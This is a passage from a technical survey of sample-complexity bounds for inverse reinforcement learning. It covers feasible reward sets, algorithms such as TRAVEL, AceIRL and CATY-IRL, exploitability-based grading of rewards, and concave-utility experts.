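At the first step, Cₕ ≤ ε requires n ≥ 8H²β/ε². Multiplying by SAH gives a total of order

(H³SA/ε²) (log(1/δ) + S),

apart from further logarithmic factors. Two of the three powers of H arise because a transition error can affect the rewards of all later steps, and the third because the learner estimates a separate transition model for each step. If the transition model doesn't change over time, the learner can pool its samples across steps, and H³ becomes H².

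For a problem with H = 12, S = 20, A = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, each round has 1,200 samples. The learner first satisfies the stopping rule after about 35 million rounds, or 4.2 × 10¹⁰ samples. The theorem in the 2023 preprint gives an upper bound of 3.5 × 10¹⁰, which can't be right because the learner is still sampling at that point. The published version corrects the logarithmic factor and gives a bound of 7.8 × 10¹⁰. With pooling, the learner would stop after about 3.5 × 10⁹ samples.

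Much of this is avoidable. The rule depends on n but not on which next states the learner observes, so the learner can compute the stopping round before sampling. Weissman's bound for a fixed sample size is therefore enough, and the learner doesn't need a bound that stays valid under repeated checks. As before, a distance of at most 0.1 requires ρ ≤ 1/19, which here means a total error of at most 1/228 at the first step. By Weissman's bound, taking 2.66 million samples for each of the 1,200 combinations, or 3.2 × 10⁹ in total, achieves this for all combinations together with probability 0.99.

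Errors can be larger at later steps because fewer rewards depend on those steps. If the learner allocates samples in proportion to (H − h + 1)², the total falls to about 1.2 × 10⁹ samples. A simulator that produces a million transitions per second would generate these in 20 minutes, compared with nearly 12 hours under the original rule.

### Problems that are hard to tell apart

To show that no learner can do much better, Metelli and colleagues construct problems that look almost the same but have feasible sets at least 2ε apart. No estimate can be closer than ε to both sets, so an accurate learner must distinguish between the problems. They use two families of problems, one for each term in log(1/δ) + S.

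In the base problem, every action in a state leads to x or y with probability 1/2 each, and the agent stays there until the end. The expert always plays the same action. In each alternative problem, one hidden action other than the expert's, in one state and at one step, leads to x with probability 1/2 + t.

The calculation from the 11-step example applies here. If d steps remain after the choice, the hidden action can lead to 2td less future reward than the expert's action, so its immediate reward can be higher in the alternative problem but not in the base problem. The sets are therefore at least td apart. With ε = 0.1 and nine steps remaining, a tilt of t = 0.022 is enough for a distance of 0.2.

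The learner must therefore distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.522. To do so with 99% confidence, it has to sample the suspect action at least 3,256 times on average. The hidden action could be any of the expert's alternatives, in any state and at any step, so the learner has to check them all. In general, t is of order ε/H and each combination of state, action and step requires on the order of log(1/δ)/t² samples, for a total of order H³SA log(1/δ)/ε².

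In the other family, the expert's action leads to each of m next states with equal probability. Every other action makes half of these states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely, and the learner doesn't know which states are in which half.

If the reward is −1 in the states that an action makes more likely and 1 in the others, the action leads to a worse future than the expert's action does, so its immediate reward can again be higher. A learner who gets a fixed share of the pattern wrong underestimates how much higher that reward can be, so the reward lies outside its estimated set. At least 2^(m/5) patterns differ from one another in a fixed share of places. By Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of identifying one of many possibilities to the information in the data, the learner needs information proportional to m. Since m is about half of S and each sample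 provides information of order (ε/H)², this family gives the term H³S²A/ε².

### What "matching up to logarithms" leaves open

The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon multiplies both by about eight, and halving ε multiplies both by about four. But the bounds are much less informative about the number of samples a particular problem requires.

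In the preprint, the lower bound has explicit constants and comes to 1.1 × 10⁵ for the example, but the proof doesn't support this number. It adds the bounds from the two families, when the argument for combining them only allows their average. The family with tilted distributions also requires at least 131 steps and, because m must be divisible by 16, at least 34 states, while the example has 12 steps and 20 states.

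The published theorem omits the constants and assumes ε ≤ 1/64, so it doesn't cover ε = 0.1. The hidden-action argument does cover the example, and the choices in its published proof give a lower bound of 6.2 × 10⁴ samples. Computing the divergence exactly and choosing a separate tilt for each step, as in the calculation with nine remaining steps, raises the bound to about 7.3 × 10⁵.

The published bounds for the example differ by a factor of more than a million. With the improvements to both, the required number of samples lies between 7.3 × 10⁵ and 1.2 × 10⁹, so the bounds still differ by a factor of about 1,600.

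With the constants in the published proofs and δ = 0.01, the bound from tilted distributions exceeds the hidden-action bound only when there are more than 30,000 states. The extra factor of S is therefore necessary in the limit, but the proofs don't show that it is necessary for problems of ordinary size.

Both bounds also describe the worst-case environment. Metelli and colleagues leave open how to measure the difficulty of an individual problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the usual measure is the gap in value between the best action and the others, but a feasible set contains rewards with every possible gap, including zero.

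### When the learner doesn't know the expert's policy

Because each query also returns an expert action, not knowing the expert's policy barely increases the number of samples that uniform sampling needs. By the time the learner meets the stopping rule in the example, it has seen about 176 million expert actions for each state and step. With high probability, these include every action that the expert takes with probability greater than one in ten million.

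The number of expert queries matters more when the expert's answers are scarce, for instance when the environment is a simulator and the expert is a person. If the expert always plays the same action in a given state and step, SH answers are enough, or 240 in the example. An expert who mixes actions requires many more answers. If it plays each of its actions with probability at least 0.01, the learner needs 1,164 answers per state and step, or about 279,000 in total, to have a 0.99 probability of finding every action the expert plays across all states and steps.

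For policies that may change from step to step, the lower bound in the preprint's appendix is

SH log(1/δ) / (8 log(1/(1 − π_min))),

where π_min is the smallest positive probability with which the expert plays an action. This comes to about 13,700 answers in the example. The corresponding upper bound adds about 660,000 samples to the cost of learning the transition model. The stopping rule in this appendix contains a reversed inequality, so that it adds a penalty when the learner has enough answers instead of when it has too few. Taken literally, the rule would never stop in the example.

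### Earlier bounds for finding one reward

Before this work, Komanduru and Honorio had studied how many samples it takes to find a single reward. Their 2019 paper, *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyses Ng and Russell's original algorithm when the expert's policy is known and rewards depend only on the state. It assumes that some reward makes every action the expert doesn't play worse by at least β, and that each state is reachable in one step with probability at least α. As Metelli and colleagues summarise the result, the algorithm finds a reward with this property from a number of trajectories of order

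(1 + γ²K²) log(1/δ) / (αβ²(1 − γ)⁴),

apart from logarithmic factors, where K is the number of possible next states.

This result is compatible with the jumps in the set of state-only rewards because of the assumption about β. In the earlier example of a jump, the two actions led to x with probabilities 0.51 and 0.5, so the largest possible gap between them was 0.02. A method that assumes β = 0.1 excludes that example. One that allows β = 0.02 needs 25 times as many trajectories by this bound, and the number goes to infinity as β approaches zero.

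In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Komanduru and Honorio showed that a learner needs on the order of S log S trajectories when there are two actions and trajectories start in each state equally often. This bound also comes from Fano's inequality, but it applies to identifying a reward within a finite collection. It doesn't contain ε because the learner either picks the right reward or doesn't, whereas the error in an estimated feasible set can take any value between 0 and 1.

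### Choosing samples with a reward in mind

Uniform sampling takes as many samples of actions that nobody would choose as of actions that determine which policy is best. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues proposed an active alternative, TRAVEL, for a learner that will use the reward in a second, target environment whose transition model it knows. The learner can query the source environment, where the expert takes the same action every time it visits a given state.

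TRAVEL proceeds in batches. After each batch, it does the following:

1. It estimates the feasible set and uses a selection rule to pick one reward from it.
2. It finds the policies that are nearly optimal for this reward in the target environment.
3. It calculates how uncertain each entry of the reward is, given the number of samples so far.
4. It distributes the next batch so as to minimise the largest total uncertainty that any of these policies would encounter.

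For uniform sampling, the same paper gives an upper bound of order

γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ′)²(1 − γ)²ε²),

where rewards lie between −R and R, γ′ is the target's discount factor, and ε is the error in optimal Q-values. If both discount factors are equal, this has 1/(1 − γ) to the fourth power. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a generative model needs only the third power, which saves a factor of 100 when γ = 0.99. The paper leaves open whether the fourth power is necessary.

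TRAVEL's bound is never worse than this in order of magnitude, and it is lower for actions that are clearly bad in the target. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is lower for an action if its loss in the target exceeds (1 − γ′) times the accuracy after the previous batch. With γ′ = 0.9 and a previous accuracy of 0.5, a loss above 0.05 is enough. Smaller batches let TRAVEL direct samples more precisely but require more computation, while a single very large batch comes close to uniform sampling.

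Both bounds lack the extra factor of S because they concern one reference reward from each set, not the Hausdorff distance. The gap in the proof for references chosen after seeing the data also affects them.

Only one of the paper's three experiments tests whether active sampling saves samples. In an average over 300 runs on a chain with six states and ten actions, TRAVEL reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed, although uniform sampling seemed better at first. The gridworld and random-problem experiments described earlier cover comparisons with copying the expert and comparisons between selection rules.

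The guarantee for the target environment also assumes that every reward feasible in the source makes the expert's target policy optimal. The commuter's two rewards violate this assumption if the target has no bridge. The paper calls the assumption unavoidable in its setting because the learner never observes the expert in the target. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, examines when rewards recovered from experts who choose better actions more often transfer to new transition laws.

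### Learning from trajectories

A learner restricted to trajectories, such as a robot or a driver, can't start in an arbitrary state, so it can't guarantee a small error in every entry of the reward. Metelli and colleagues note that their lower bound extends to such learners if the error in each entry is weighted by the highest probability with which any policy visits it.

AceIRL, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from trajectories with a fixed starting state. Its simpler, greedy version computes a bound on the error in the estimated reward for each state, action and step. This bound shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. The algorithm then plans a policy that maximizes the total bound along its path in the estimated environment, and follows it for a fixed number of episodes. It stops when four times the largest total that any policy could accumulate from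 the starting state is at most ε.

The full version makes two changes. It predicts how much the next batch of episodes will reduce the uncertainty, so that it doesn't keep returning to places where a few visits would be enough. It also considers only policies that are nearly optimal for a reward picked from the current estimated set. The learner then chooses its exploration policy before each batch by solving a convex optimisation problem.

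Both versions have a bound of order H⁵R²SA/ε², for rewards between 0 and R. Lindner and colleagues obtain the same order for uniform sampling with a generative model. The bound has H⁵ rather than H³ because ε is measured in units of return. An error in the reward can add up over H steps, so the learner has to estimate rewards H times as accurately, which takes H² times as many samples. Including the factor of S that Zhao and colleagues found missing would make the bound H⁵S²A/ε² when R = 1.

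For the full version, there is a second bound of order

H⁴R²SA ε′² / (g²ε²),

where ε′ is the accuracy before the last batch and g is the smallest advantage in absolute value. The published theorem takes this minimum over all actions. Optimal actions have an advantage of zero, so g is zero and the bound is infinite. It becomes informative only if the minimum excludes optimal actions, and even then a reward with nearly tied actions makes it very large.

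The guarantee is also weaker than a bound on the Hausdorff distance, because the error it limits can be zero even when the true and estimated sets are as far apart as possible.

The experiments measure the loss of the policy that the learner would use, on a scale where the best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The table gives the number of samples needed to bring this loss below 0.4, averaged over 50 runs. Uniform sampling and TRAVEL use a generative model, while the other three methods learn from trajectories. Batches have 50 episodes in the Four Paths and Double Chain problems.

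| Problem | Uniform sampling | TRAVEL | Random exploration | Greedy AceIRL | Full AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Random problems | 22 | 27 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
| Chain | 78 | 76 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 35 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

In Four Paths, the agent starts in the middle of four chains of states, one of which leads to a reward. Full AceIRL clearly beats random exploration in Four Paths and Double Chain, but not in the random problems or the gridworld, which are so small that random exploration soon covers them. The greedy version does worse than random exploration in Four Paths. The number of samples needed also depends on batch size. With 200 episodes per batch instead of 50, full AceIRL needs 16,160 samples in Four Paths and 20,400 in Double Chain.

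A generative model helps much more in these experiments than the bounds suggest. The bounds for AceIRL and uniform sampling have the same order, but AceIRL needs nearly six times as many samples in both Four Paths and Double Chain. TRAVEL does better than uniform sampling in three of the five problems and worse on the random ones. The two perform equally well on the chain, although TRAVEL's original experiment had shown it reducing the number of samples there by more than half. The comparison isn't exact, because Lindner and colleagues use a modified TRAVEL that uses the estimated environment as its target, and a loss of 0.4 is a lenient threshold.

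These sample counts are far smaller than the billions in the worst-case bounds, partly because a learner can find a good policy for one reward long before it has an accurate estimate of the whole set of feasible rewards.

Large state spaces are a further obstacle. In the bound for uniform sampling, going from 20 states to 2,000 multiplies the S² term by 10,000. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* observes that no algorithm then available for estimating the feasible set could handle large state spaces, and studies linear Markov decision processes, in which a limited number of known features determine the transition probabilities.

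## Grading each reward by how far the expert falls short of its optimum

Under a feasible set, every reward outside the set counts as equally wrong. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli object to this in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*. In their example, an expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, and picks the muffin. Rewards of 0.99, 1 and −1 for the three foods are not feasible, because the cake is slightly better than the muffin. Rewards of −1, −1 and 1 are also not feasible, but they are much further off because they make the soup far better than the muffin.

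Lazzati and colleagues grade rewards by the expert's exploitability, the best achievable return minus the expert's own:

E(r) = max J(π; r) − J(πᴱ; r), with the maximum over all policies π

The first reward has an exploitability of 0.01, and the second has an exploitability of 2. The rewards with E(r) = 0 make up the occupancy form of the feasible set. This framework is called reward compatibility. Its (ε, δ) guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate of E(r) is within ε of the true value simultaneously for all rewards under consideration.

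### Why the set jumps and exploitability doesn't

In the two-action example, exploitability is the larger of the two advantages:

E(r) = p(r₁ − r₂) if r₁ ≥ r₂, and (1 − p)(r₂ − r₁) otherwise.

Over the square of possible rewards, this function is zero along the diagonal and rises on both sides, steeply on one and with a slope proportional to p on the other. Its maximum on the gentler side, at the reward (1, −1), is only 2p. As p falls to zero, that side flattens and the function hardly changes. The feasible set, where the function is zero, remains the diagonal as long as p is positive. At p = 0 the function is zero on the whole gentler side, so the feasible set jumps from the diagonal to a triangle, a Hausdorff distance of 1.

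The same continuity holds in larger problems. For rewards between −1 and 1, the inner products ⟨d, r⟩ and ⟨d̂, r⟩ differ by at most the total error ‖d − d̂‖. If the observer knows the transition model, it can compute the best return exactly, so its estimate of any reward's normalised exploitability is off by at most the total error. With probability 0.95, the 30,123 draws that Weissman's bound required for 50 state-action pairs therefore give every reward's normalised exploitability to within 0.05. This requires no assumption about π_min, because an action that the expert rarely takes contributes little to its return.

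The better measure depends on how the reward will be used. Suppose the true reward is (0, 0) and the observer settles on (1, −1). An agent that plans with this reward always plays action 1 and loses nothing, because the two actions are equally good. If action 1 later carries a penalty of 0.5, the agent still plays it and loses 0.5. Exploitability works well for checking whether a proposed reward accounts for the expert's behaviour in the environment where the observer saw it. The Hausdorff distance protects against errors that matter after such a change, but using it means treating even the expert's rarest action as deliberate, which is unwise if the expert sometimes makes mistakes.

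### Accepting rewards up to a threshold

Lazzati and colleagues turn the grades into a yes-or-no answer by accepting a reward if its exploitability is at most a threshold Δ. If estimates are accurate to within ε, a learner that accepts rewards with estimated exploitability up to Δ + ε keeps every reward it should, and accepts none whose true exploitability exceeds Δ + 2ε. Lowering the cut-off to Δ − ε prevents all false acceptances, but may reject rewards whose true exploitability is between Δ − 2ε and Δ.

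A positive threshold also removes the jump. Let R_Δ be the set of rewards with exploitability at most Δ and R̂_Δ its estimate. If r is in R_Δ, its estimated exploitability is at most Δ + ε. Multiplying r by λ = Δ/(Δ + ε) multiplies the estimate by λ too, provided that the learner computes it from fixed estimates of the occupancies and the transition model. So λr is in R̂_Δ, and none of its entries differs from r by more than 1 − λ. The argument also works with the sets swapped, which gives

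D(R_Δ, R̂_Δ) ≤ ε / (Δ + ε)

With Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the distance is at most 0.09. With Δ = 0, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. Because the proof only rescales rewards, the bound also holds for state-only rewards, whose feasible set can change abruptly after a tiny change in the transition model. However, R_Δ is larger than the feasible set. In the two-action example with p = 0.05 and Δ = 0.1, R_Δ contains the whole triangle.

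### Linear structure doesn't rescue the feasible set

In a linear Markov decision process, a known feature vector φ(s, a) with d entries describes each state-action pair. The reward and the probability of each next state are both inner products of φ(s, a) with unknown weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning can use this structure to learn from a number of samples that depends on d and not on the number of states S.

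*Reward Compatibility* gives a short proof that no such saving is possible for the feasible set. The proof uses a problem with one step, S states, two actions and a single feature that equals 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. In every state, the reward is then the same number θ for action 1 and 0 for action 2. If the expert always plays action 1, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If it plays action 2 in one state and action 1 in the rest, only θ = 0 is feasible. These two feasible sets are a distance of 1 apart, and a learner that has not queried the exceptional state can't tell which is correct.

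According to the theorem, the learner needs at least S expert queries. This bound is slightly too strong for a fixed δ. With 100 states and δ = 0.05, a learner can skip five states at random and miss the exception with probability 0.05. But the required number of queries still grows in proportion to S.

The difficulty comes from the expert's policy, because linearity imposes no structure on it. Lazzati and colleagues show that a learner that already knows the policy can estimate the feasible set from on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

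The example also shows how restricting rewards to linear ones can leave only the zero reward. The 2024 paper gives a general condition for this, namely that no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of all other actions. But the condition pools features from different states, while an action's optimality depends only on comparisons within its state, so the condition can hold even when a nonzero reward makes the expert optimal. Suppose the expert's action has feature 1 and its alternative 0.6 in one state, and 0.5 and 0 in another. No cut-off separates {1, 0.5} from {0.6, 0}, yet any positive weight makes the expert optimal.

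Measuring error by exploitability removes the need to query every state. If each of the S states is equally likely at the start, the expert with one exception falls short of the optimum by only θ/S when θ is positive. With a million states, wrongly accepting θ = 1 is an error of one millionth.

### CATY-IRL and reward-free exploration

The algorithm that Lazzati and colleagues built on this idea, CATY-IRL, has a fixed set of expert trajectories but can explore the environment itself. It works in two phases:

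1. It explores without using the demonstrations, and collects enough data to plan well for any reward it may later receive. This task is known as reward-free exploration.
2. It receives a reward and estimates the expert's return by averaging that reward's total over the expert's trajectories. It then uses the exploration data to estimate the best return, subtracts, and compares the difference with the threshold.

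The table gives the published upper bounds, omitting logarithmic factors. Here ε is an error in total return over H steps, and each episode has H transitions.

| Setting | Expert trajectories | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states, one reward | H² log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² |
| Finite states, all rewards | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Linear, d features | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

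The number of states doesn't appear in the last row. The expert's part of the bounds comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For H = 12, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the published proof requires 1,726 trajectories for a single reward. The proof assumes that returns span a range of H, but with rewards between −1 and 1 the range is 2H, which raises the number to 6,903.

To cover all rewards, the proof adds up the failure probabilities for the 2^(SAH) rewards whose entries are all 1 or −1, since the worst reward is always one of these. With 20 states, 5 actions and the correct range, this takes about 965,000 trajectories. The argument that Canonne uses for the total error, applied at each step, does better:

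n ≥ 4H²(√(SA) + √(2 ln(2/δ)))² / ε²

This comes to about 101,000 trajectories, which is fewer by a factor of H. The same formula holds for linear rewards under the usual scaling of features and weights, with the number of features, d, in place of SA. Ten features then require about 24,000 trajectories, regardless of the number of states.

For exploration with finitely many states, Lazzati and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order as the upper bound. CATY-IRL reaches this bound without using the demonstrations to guide exploration, so a learner that did use them could save at most logarithmic factors in the worst case. A similar construction shows that reward-free exploration needs on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes. The best earlier lower bound had S/H in place of S. Neither paper tests CATY-IRL in experiments.

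### Continuous states and actions

CATY-IRL grades rewards that someone else proposes. For environments with continuous states and actions, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, instead compute one reward with low exploitability. They work with costs, which the expert minimises. For a cost c and a function u of the state, define the slack

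g(x, a) = c(x, a) − u(x) + γ E[u(x′)],

where x′ is the next state. If some u makes the slack nonnegative everywhere and zero along the expert's path, the expert is optimal, by the duality argument used earlier for the occupancy form. Kamoutsi and colleagues relax both conditions. They call a cost ε-inverse feasible if, for some u, the slack is never below −ε and its discounted total along the expert's path is at most ε. They prove that this holds exactly when the expert's total cost is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of the optimum. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 101, so ε = 0.01 allows an exploitability of 1.01.

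Their method writes c and u as weighted sums of known basis functions, checks the slack at randomly chosen state-action pairs, and finds the smallest ε that satisfies the conditions there. This minimisation is a convex programme, so the learner does not have to solve a planning problem for each candidate cost. Smoothness assumptions on the costs and transitions extend the guarantee from the sampled pairs to all others.

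The number of pairs grows roughly as ε^(−D), where D is the total number of state and action dimensions. Halving ε multiplies it by about 4 with one state variable and one action variable, and by about 64 with six variables in total. The bound on expert trajectories has no exponent that depends on D, but it is still about 520 million for nine basis functions with values between −1 and 1, weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The limit on the weights makes a factor of nine in the proof unnecessary, and removing it lowers the bound to about 58 million.

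In a test with one state variable and one action variable, repeated 1,000 times, the method needed far fewer samples than the theory requires.

### The zero reward and the scale of rewards

The most obvious objection to grading by exploitability is that the zero reward gets a perfect grade, even though an agent that plans with it may do anything. To exclude such solutions, Kamoutsi and colleagues require the slack to sum to 1 over the state-action space. They prove that this rules out constant costs when ε = 0, assuming every region is reachable from the starting states.

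When ε is positive, the zero cost can again meet the conditions. In the test problem, γ is 0.99 and the state-action space has an area of 400. With c = 0 and u = −0.25 everywhere, the slack is 0.0025 at every point, which adds up to 1 over the whole space. The discounted total of the slack along any path is 0.25, so the zero cost meets all the conditions once ε reaches 0.25.

Scale causes a related problem, because multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies its exploitability by the same number. In the two-action example with p = 0.05, the reward (−1, 1) has an exploitability of 1.9. Dividing this reward by 100 leaves its wrong prediction unchanged but lowers its exploitability to 0.019, which is below a threshold of 0.1.

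*Reward Compatibility* considers a multiplicative grade, the expert's return divided by the best return, for rewards that are never negative. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves this ratio unchanged, but adding a constant can change it. If the muffin and the soup earn 0 and the cake earns 1, the muffin-eater's ratio is 0. Adding 99 to all three rewards raises it to 0.99 without changing any preference. Lazzati and colleagues keep the additive version because it is easier to analyse and more common in reinforcement learning.

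Another option is to divide exploitability by the gap between the best and worst returns. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it then leaves the grade unchanged. However, the grade is undefined for the zero reward and unreliable near it, because the gap there is small and an error of ε in return becomes an error of ε divided by the gap.

None of these adjustments resolves the kind of ambiguity that left the commuter's tunnel and ferry unranked. If the muffin earns 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup −1, swapping the rewards for the cake and the soup leaves exploitability at 0.01. Lazzati and colleagues reply that the two reward functions should get the same grade, because the demonstrations contain no information about either food.

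Low exploitability therefore doesn't make a reward safe to plan with. According to *Reward Compatibility*, it is enough that every near-optimal policy under the reward has occupancies close to the expert's. An agent that follows one of these policies behaves almost like the expert, so it performs nearly as well under the true reward.

### How much slack to allow

We must also choose the threshold. Econometricians face the same choice when their data are compatible with a whole set of parameters. In *Estimation and Confidence Regions for Parameter Sets in Econometric Models* (2007), Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer describe such a set as the minimisers of a criterion function. They estimate it by keeping every parameter whose sample criterion is within some slack of the minimum. The slack shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sampling error.

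If exploitability is the criterion, the slack fixes one of the failures of state-only rewards. In the earlier example, two actions each lead to state x with probability exactly 0.5 and otherwise to y, and without slack the estimated set nearly always excludes half of the feasible rewards. With 10,000 samples of each action, the estimated probabilities typically differ by about 0.007, so the estimated exploitability of the worst excluded reward is typically about 0.014. A slack of 0.05 therefore keeps all the feasible rewards in the estimated set with probability above 0.999.

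The same slack is too large if the expert's action leads to x with probability 0.51. A reward of −1 in x and 1 in y is then infeasible, but its exploitability is only 0.02, so the estimate keeps it until the slack falls below that value. This eventually happens in any fixed environment, but still no single sample size is enough for all environments.

Slack can also make a good estimate worse. In the two-action example without slack, a record that contains both actions gives exactly the diagonal. But if the estimate of p is 0.05, a slack of 0.02 admits rewards with r₁ − r₂ as large as 0.4, which are up to 0.2 from the diagonal.

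### Averaging the feasible rewards

A learner that needs a single reward can avoid the threshold by averaging. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives formulas for the centroid, or average, of a bounded part of the feasible set. Return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the highest return under the average reward also has the highest average return over that part of the set. The zero reward is a single point in a continuum, so it has no effect on the average.

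In the calculation for an optimal expert who plays one action per state, each value V(s) ranges over an interval centred on zero, and each unplayed action's advantage ranges from −C to 0, for some constant C. The values average to zero and the advantages to −C/2, so the explicit formula for feasible rewards gives an average reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −C/2 for all others. Apart from scale, an observer can write down this reward from the policy alone.

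A different weighting can give a different prediction. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the feasible rewards with entries between −1 and 1 have a centroid of about 0.03 for "go", −0.36 for "stay" and 0.30 for s1. If "stay" and "go" again swap their effects, choosing "stay" to reach s1 is worth 2.34 under this centroid, and always choosing "go" is worth 0.33. Under the centroid based on values and advantages, always choosing "go" is best. The demonstrations provide no basis for choosing between the weightings, because every reward in both averages is feasible.

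## Equilibrium-based bounds for experts with concave utilities

Exploitability compares the expert's return with the best return, where each return is the inner product ⟨d, r⟩ of an occupancy measure d and a fixed reward r. Some goals don't have this form. In exploration, for example, another visit to a state is worth less the more time the agent already spends there. Concave-utility reinforcement learning covers such goals by replacing ⟨d, r⟩ with a concave function F(d), which the agent maximises over the attainable occupancy measures. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which F is linear.

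Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, give several examples. An explorer maximises the entropy of its state occupancies, −Σ d(s) ln d(s), which is highest when it divides its time evenly. An imitator minimises the distance between its own occupancy measure and a target. A third kind of agent likes reward but also prefers to stay near a habit, with occupancy measure b:

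F(d) = ⟨d, r⟩ − λ KL(d‖b), where KL(d‖b) = Σ d(s, a) ln [d(s, a)/b(s, a)]

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the habit, and λ sets how strongly the utility penalises departing from it. Çelikok and colleagues use this utility to model people with limited attention, for whom b is the behaviour that takes the least mental effort.

They also list two kinds of risk-averse agent, one that subtracts the variance of its return from the mean and one that looks only at the average of its worst outcomes. Neither fits the definition, even in a one-step problem. If an agent earns −1 with probability p and 1 otherwise, its mean minus its variance is 1 − 6p + 4p², which is convex in p. The average of the worst tenth of outcomes is also convex in p. A cautious agent that judges each policy by the worst of several possible reward functions does fit, because the minimum of linear functions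 is concave.

### A captain who avoids the best port

Çelikok and colleagues illustrate the problem for inverse reinforcement learning with a captain who can sail to one of three ports. Port A is worth 10, port B 5 and port C 1, while entering shark-infested water carries a penalty of 100. The ship always goes where the captain steers, but the captain is under mental strain and knows that mistakes are likely. The route to A leaves no room for error, so the captain takes a noisy but safer course to B.

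For example, suppose the route to A has one narrow channel, where the captain's habitual steering drifts among the sharks one time in ten. Steering more carefully carries a penalty of λ times the divergence from this habit. With λ = 60, the captain does best by drifting about 1.7% of the time. The route to A is then worth 4.7 after subtracting the penalty, less than the 5 that the captain gets from B without extra effort.

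An agent that maximised reward would steer perfectly and collect 10 at A. The observed behaviour is therefore not optimal in the ordinary sense under the captain's true reward, so the standard feasible set excludes that reward. More demonstrations can't correct this, because the set would exclude the true reward even if we knew the captain's policy exactly.

The same thing happens in the two-action example. Suppose the habit is to play each action half the time, the reward is (1, −1) and λ is 2/ln 19 (about 0.68). The best policy plays each action with probability proportional to b exp(r/λ), which gives 0.95 and 0.05. An observer who assumes ordinary reward maximisation infers the diagonal as the feasible reward set, which is as far from the true reward as possible.

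The rewards on the diagonal don't describe this agent well either, because they make every policy optimal, whereas F has a single maximiser. Zahavy and co-authors proved more generally that, for some concave utilities, no reward that depends only on the state and action has the same set of optimal policies as the utility. Çelikok and colleagues start from this result.

The first version of the paper by Çelikok and colleagues, from May 2024, made the stronger claim that the standard feasible set can be empty. This is false, because the set always contains the zero reward. The second version replaced the claim with the captain example.

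### The agent as a crowd

One way around the problem is to let the reward depend on the occupancy measure. In a mean-field game, a very large crowd of identical agents acts at once, and each agent's reward r(s, a, d) depends on the crowd's occupancy measure d. A single agent is too small to change d, so it treats the rewards as fixed and faces an ordinary decision problem. The crowd is in equilibrium if no agent could gain by behaving differently from the rest.

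Write r(d) for the list of all rewards when the crowd's occupancy measure is d. The exploitability of d is the most that one agent could gain by leaving the crowd:

φ(d; r) = max ⟨d′, r(d)⟩ − ⟨d, r(d)⟩, with the maximum over all attainable d′

Geist and colleagues proved that every concave-utility problem is a mean-field game in which the reward is the gradient of the utility, r(d) = ∇F(d). Because F is concave and the set of attainable d is convex, d maximises F exactly when no move within the set increases F to first order, that is, when ⟨∇F(d), d′ − d⟩ ≤ 0 for every attainable d′. For this reward, the condition is equivalent to φ(d; r) = 0, so the maximisers of F are the equilibria of the game.

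The crowd here is only a mathematical device. There is one agent, and the crowd's occupancy measure is the agent's own. For the explorer, the gradient is −ln d(s) − 1, so a state pays more the less often the agent visits it. For the agent with a habit, it is

r(d) = r − λ [ln(d/b) + 1]

In the two-action example, the rewards of 1 and −1 both become −0.115 when the agent plays the actions with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. Action 2 has the lower reward, but the agent plays it much less often than it would by habit, so playing it slightly more would reduce the penalty for departing from that habit. At the optimum, the two effects cancel.

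Because F is concave, it lies on or below its tangents, so F(d′) ≤ F(d) + ⟨∇F(d), d′ − d⟩. The agent's utility F(d) therefore falls short of its maximum by at most the exploitability φ(d; r), though the shortfall can be much smaller.

### The feasible set for concave utilities

Çelikok and colleagues define the new feasible set as all occupancy-dependent rewards r with φ(dᴱ; r) = 0, where dᴱ is the expert's occupancy measure. For rewards that don't depend on occupancy, this condition reduces to the occupancy form of the ordinary feasible set, so the new set contains the old one. It also contains the captain's true goal, written as a reward minus a penalty for effort.

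But the condition evaluates r only at dᴱ. It doesn't constrain what the reward would be if the expert behaved differently, so without further restrictions the set is little more informative than the ordinary one. It even includes utilities that the expert minimises. Suppose an expert plays two actions equally often, and take the gradient of (d₁ − d₂)² as the reward. Both entries are zero at dᴱ = (0.5, 0.5), so the exploitability is zero, but the utility is at its lowest there. Requiring F to be concave excludes this case. Geist and colleagues show that concavity is equivalent to a condition on the rewards called monotonicity, ⟨d − d′, r(d) − r(d′)⟩ ≤ 0 for all d and d′, which means roughly that crowding lowers the reward.

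Most of the information has to come from assumptions about the form of the reward. If an observer of the two-action expert knows the habit and λ, the 5% rate determines r₁ − r₂ exactly, since

r₁ − r₂ = λ ln [(1 − p)/p]

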